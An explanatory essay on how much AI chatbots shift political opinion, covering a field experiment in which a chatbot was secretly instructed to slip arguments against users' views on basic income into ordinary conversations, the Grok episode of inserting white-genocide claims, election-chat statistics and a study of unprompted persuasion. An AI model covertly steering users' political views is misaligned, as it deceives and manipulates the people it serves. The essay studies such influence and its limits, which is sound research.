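Researchers could run the missing experiment without much difficulty. They would choose a belief that participants have rarely heard disputed, and randomly assign each participant to receive a refutational essay, a warning about the chatbot's motive, both or neither. A week later, each participant would talk to a chatbot that argued against the belief. Half of the chatbots would use only arguments that the essay had refuted, and the rest could use any argument. If McGuire was right, the essay should protect people well against the restricted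 chatbots and less well against the others. If Tomaino is right, the essay should work better when people also receive the warning. The researchers should repeat the experiment with a mistaken belief and a truthful chatbot, because a defence that works equally well there would also stop people from learning that they are wrong.

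## How often persuasive conversations occur in everyday use

Almost every experiment so far has paid people to have a persuasive conversation, which guarantees that one happens. Outside a study, someone could go years without discussing a policy such as a congestion charge with a chatbot. AI's influence on opinion in everyday life therefore depends on both how often such conversations happen and how persuasive they are. In the best test so far, a chatbot slipped arguments into people's ordinary conversations for eight weeks and hardly changed their views.

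### Receiving and accepting a message

William McGuire divided persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message, which means encountering it and taking it in, and then accept it. The political scientist John Zaller built a theory of public opinion on the same division in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In the simplest version of this model, the chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they accept it once they have received it.

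Suppose 100,000 people vote in a referendum on the congestion charge in Anna's city, and a conversation with a chatbot raises the share voting yes by 10 percentage points among the people who have it. If every voter had the conversation, the charge would gain 10,000 votes. If only 2 per cent did, it would gain 200 votes, or 0.2 per cent of the total, even though the chatbot would be just as persuasive.

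Zaller argued that people who follow politics receive more messages but accept fewer of them, because they know enough to notice when a message conflicts with their outlook. People who ignore politics accept more of what reaches them, but little does. Here are some invented chances for a campaign on a new local issue:

| | Receives the message | Accepts it if received | Changes their mind |
|---|---|---|---|
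| Ben, who ignores politics | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| Anna, who reads the news most days | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Carla, who follows the council closely | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |

In everyday life, Anna is the most likely to change her mind. An experiment would rank Ben as the most likely, because it delivers the message to everyone and so measures only who accepts it. Experiments can therefore correctly show whose views give way in a conversation but still mislead about whose views change in everyday life. If a campaign became so prominent that even Ben heard it, he would change his mind more often than Anna.

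### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

A company that runs a chatbot could reach people like Ben by having it raise politics uninvited. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed white genocide in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested a much subtler version in a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

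The researchers built their own chatbot app, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first used the app for four weeks to get used to it and come to trust it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups for the next eight weeks. In the stealth group (1,422 people), the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's existing view of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. It was to do this only when a conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or poverty, at most once per conversation, and in a sentence or two. Another 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but ended with one conversation openly about basic income.

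| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Same effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Effect on the share on the chatbot's side over a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 pp | 21 pp |
| Typical number of words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The hidden arguments plausibly moved people by between zero and 0.07 SD, and none of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected an effect. But the models could persuade people. In a separate test, an open conversation about basic income moved people by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude.

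The chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of the stealth group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economics story to the app's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, for all three groups. By the end, still only 60 per cent of the stealth group had seen a mention, even though the researchers paid participants for every week in which they held at least ten conversations.

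These missing conversations explain only part of the small effect. Basic income sometimes came up without an argument for the assigned side, and being in the stealth group raised the share of people who encountered such an argument by 51 percentage points. If those people had moved by 0.36 SD, as people did in the open conversation, the average effect across the whole group would have been 0.36 × 0.51, or about 0.18 SD. Dividing the actual effect by 0.51 gives an estimate of about 0.07 SD for the people who encountered the arguments, still only a fifth of the effect of an open conversation.

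Some of the remaining difference may exist because the effect faded over time. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas people in the stealth group might have last read about basic income weeks earlier. Among people who had a conversation where the subject could come up within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD. That comparison is rough, because Velez and colleagues had not planned it and who was included depended on how people used the app. Taken at face value, it suggests that three factors explain the tenfold gap. About half the people never received an argument, about half of the effect on the others had faded, and even a recent passing mention had only two fifths of the effect of a full conversation.

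The experiment found no sign that more exposure had more effect. The researchers used each person's first four weeks of conversations to predict how often the chatbot would have an opening for persuasion. The third of the stealth group with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the third with the fewest, but their attitudes moved no further. Both averages are small, however. If the effect had been proportional to the number of conversations, attitudes in the two subgroups would have differed by only about 0.03 SD, which the experiment could not have detected. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a chatbot brought up basic income every day.

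The stealth group partly noticed that the app was trying to persuade them. They rated it 0.13 SD higher than the ordinary group did on whether it was trying to persuade them, and 0.12 SD higher on bias. The open conversation raised the same two ratings by 1.55 and 1.28 SD. The stealth group was also slightly less willing to recommend the app or keep using it (0.11 SD each), so Velez and colleagues conclude that manipulation has a commercial cost. The behavioural evidence for such a cost is thin. The stealth group trusted the app about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, though participants were paid to use it, which may have kept some from leaving.

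### Why basic income was an easy subject

The researchers chose basic income, an issue on which they expected people's views to move easily. Few politicians discuss it, and those who have endorsed similar ideas range from Donald Trump to Bernie Sanders, so voters have no clear party line to follow. Basic income also comes up naturally in more conversations than most political issues. On the researchers' app, 1.8 per cent of conversations were about economic problems and 4.5 per cent about everyday money or work, compared with 0.3 per cent about immigration and 0.04 per cent about abortion. AI companies have an interest in the issue too, since some of their leaders see a basic income as a response to job losses from AI.

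A chatbot following the same instruction would have had far fewer chances to persuade users about abortion, and their opinions would have been firmer, so its effect would probably have been smaller than 0.034 SD. A determined company could do more than the researchers did, for instance by training the model to persuade, feeding it biased sources or having it raise the subject more often. But covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's replies, and Velez and colleagues point out that independent auditors could look for it by sending the same questions repeatedly and checking whether the replies change.

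### How often people bring up politics

A chatbot has its best chance to persuade people when they raise politics themselves. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* analysed data from April and May 2026. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) examined 250,000 American conversations from a week in late September. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives figures for Election Day.

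| Conversations counted | When | Share of US conversations with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly about politics or public records | April and May | 0.5% |
| Touching on politics, public policy or social issues | Late September | 5.75% |
| About elections or voting | Late September | 0.51% |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | Late September | 0.01% |
| Touching on politics | Election Day | About 10% |
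| About elections or voting | Election Day | More than 5% |

The figures for spring and autumn differ mostly because they measure different things, but the share of conversations about elections did rise about tenfold between late September and Election Day. In the field experiment, which ended five weeks before the vote, 0.7 per cent of conversations were about the midterms.

The share of conversations on a topic can understate how many people raise it. If the average user has 20 conversations a week and nobody asks for voting advice twice, 0.01 per cent of conversations means that one user in 500 asked for it that week. One request before an election can influence a vote. The figures also cover only one chatbot, which about 4 per cent of American adults used in a given week in April 2026, according to a survey by Epoch AI and Ipsos. ChatGPT users may talk about politics more or less often.

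Most people who raise politics want information. In the spring data, nearly half of political conversations produced an explanation, and only 3 per cent produced advice or a recommendation. On Election Day people again mostly asked for facts, such as where a candidate stood on an issue. But Anthropic found that they were much more likely to want help deciding how to vote in low-profile contests, such as judicial elections and ballot measures.

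In Zaller's theory, the people who are easiest to persuade seldom receive a message. Chatbot use doesn't fit this pattern well, because a voter who knows nothing about two candidates for judge has a reason to ask a chatbot about them and few opinions with which to resist the answer. The largest effect in the election experiments likewise came from a ballot measure. Chatbots may therefore matter most in contests that newspapers and campaigns ignore.

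### How few people accept an invitation

A campaign without a popular chatbot of its own has to persuade people to start a conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* reports a test of this on Meta's platforms, using an advertisement that offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 (0.9 per cent) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, assuming that each conversation raised support by 5 points in the long run, as it had in the laboratory.

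The researchers estimate that a vote won by chatbot costs $48 to $74, depending on how a campaign recruits people, and that one won by video advertising costs $100. But they assume that videos are only 1 per cent as effective in real life as in an experiment, while chatbots keep their full effect. The 12 experts they consulted gave a median estimate of 14 per cent for videos. At that rate, a vote won by video costs only about $7, and one won by chatbot is roughly seven to ten times as expensive. The 1 per cent figure may still be right, since campaign advertising usually has little effect on general elections, but the claim that chatbots are cheaper is very uncertain.

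### Will the effects stay small?

Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still, so these bottlenecks will limit the influence of persuasive AI for the foreseeable future. He wrote this in September 2026, and the field experiment published in November supports him on attention. Linch doubts AI's persuasive power mainly because of the lack of visible influence.

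That last argument would be stronger if influence were easy to see. Nobody would notice a one-point shift in national opinion about basic income, because polling errors and the effects of that month's news would hide it. We may also see little influence only because few organisations have tried to persuade people with AI. The researchers who ran the contest between AI and human persuaders think that, as access to these systems grows, the remaining question is "how, where, and on whose behalf this capability will be exercised" (quoted by Jack Clark in *Import AI 462*, 2026).

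Small effects could decide a close election, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. In a two-way race with 100,000 voters, the margin changes by 2,000 votes if 1 per cent of them switch sides. But the estimated 1-point effect of hidden arguments came from an easy issue, and its plausible range runs from −1.6 to 3.7. In the American election experiment, an open conversation moved at most about 1.5 per cent of people to a candidate. If hidden arguments were a tenth as effective in that case too, they would change the margin by about 300 votes, or by 150 if only half of the voters used chatbots. A few races are that close, but the company would have to pick the right one in advance and keep its instruction secret.

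A more serious objection to Simon's argument is that people increasingly seek advice from chatbots themselves, which removes the problem of getting their attention. About half of American adults use chatbots. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes one user, Adam Johnson of West Virginia, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. A reader commenting on the Free Systems article suggested that answers might influence such people more than they influence participants in an experiment, because voters tend to ask about subjects they are still unsure about.

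However, people who ask for advice tend to supply their own values. Johnson told ChatGPT that he usually votes Republican but avoids candidates from Trump's movement, and it compared the candidates against criteria he had chosen. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports on a liberal Democrat who wanted to keep a Republican out of the final round of the Los Angeles mayoral race. Claude accepted her political commitment and advised her only on how to act on it, recommending that she vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of Nithya Raman. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that chatbots may select material that pushes people further in the direction they were already leaning, making them more confident without teaching them more. Such advice could change many votes in obscure contests while strengthening party loyalties.

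Models also use persuasive techniques when nobody has asked them to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, starting from Reddit questions about marketing, politics, mental health and how things work. All but three of the 7,657 model replies they analysed contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4 per cent of 372 human replies to the same Reddit posts. The models relied on logical appeals about three times as often as people did (68.9 against 22.6 per cent).

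These numbers are less alarming than they sound, because the list of 40 techniques includes logical appeals and encouragement. An explanation of why bread rises could count as persuasion. Longer replies also have more room for at least one technique. The study used simulated users and did not measure whether they changed their minds. When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be persuasive, the share of replies that encouraged people to reflect fell from about 21 per cent to 3.7 per cent, so ordinary replies differ considerably from those in persuasion experiments.

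The audit is still a reminder that AI can influence people without making a political argument. Writing assistants changed opinions by suggesting half-sentences, and people who use one every day would see its suggestions far more often than the stealth group came across basic income. The field experiment tested only one method on one issue, and a bias in everything a popular chatbot writes might have a larger effect.

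### Views that nobody has argued with

The stealth group's views of basic income were stable because hardly anyone had argued with its members at length, though an outside observer could easily have mistaken that stability for firmness. After eight weeks of occasional arguments, members held almost the same views as everyone else. People from the same sample, with the same spread of opinions, moved ten times as far in one conversation.

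Some commitments seem to survive because they have already been tested. By September 2024, American voters had heard months of argument about Trump and Harris, and a chatbot with their full attention still changed their views only slightly. Anna's marriage has survived a bad year. By contrast, the Dutch students whose faith in education gave way after a single essay had probably never had to defend it.

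A survey cannot easily distinguish beliefs that have already faced good objections from unexamined ones, because the ratings may be equally high. The difference would start to matter if people regularly discussed their opinions with a chatbot. Beliefs that had already faced good objections would be at little extra risk, but unexamined ones would lose the protection of never being brought up, and the people who held them might be as surprised as the researchers by how quickly those beliefs gave way.
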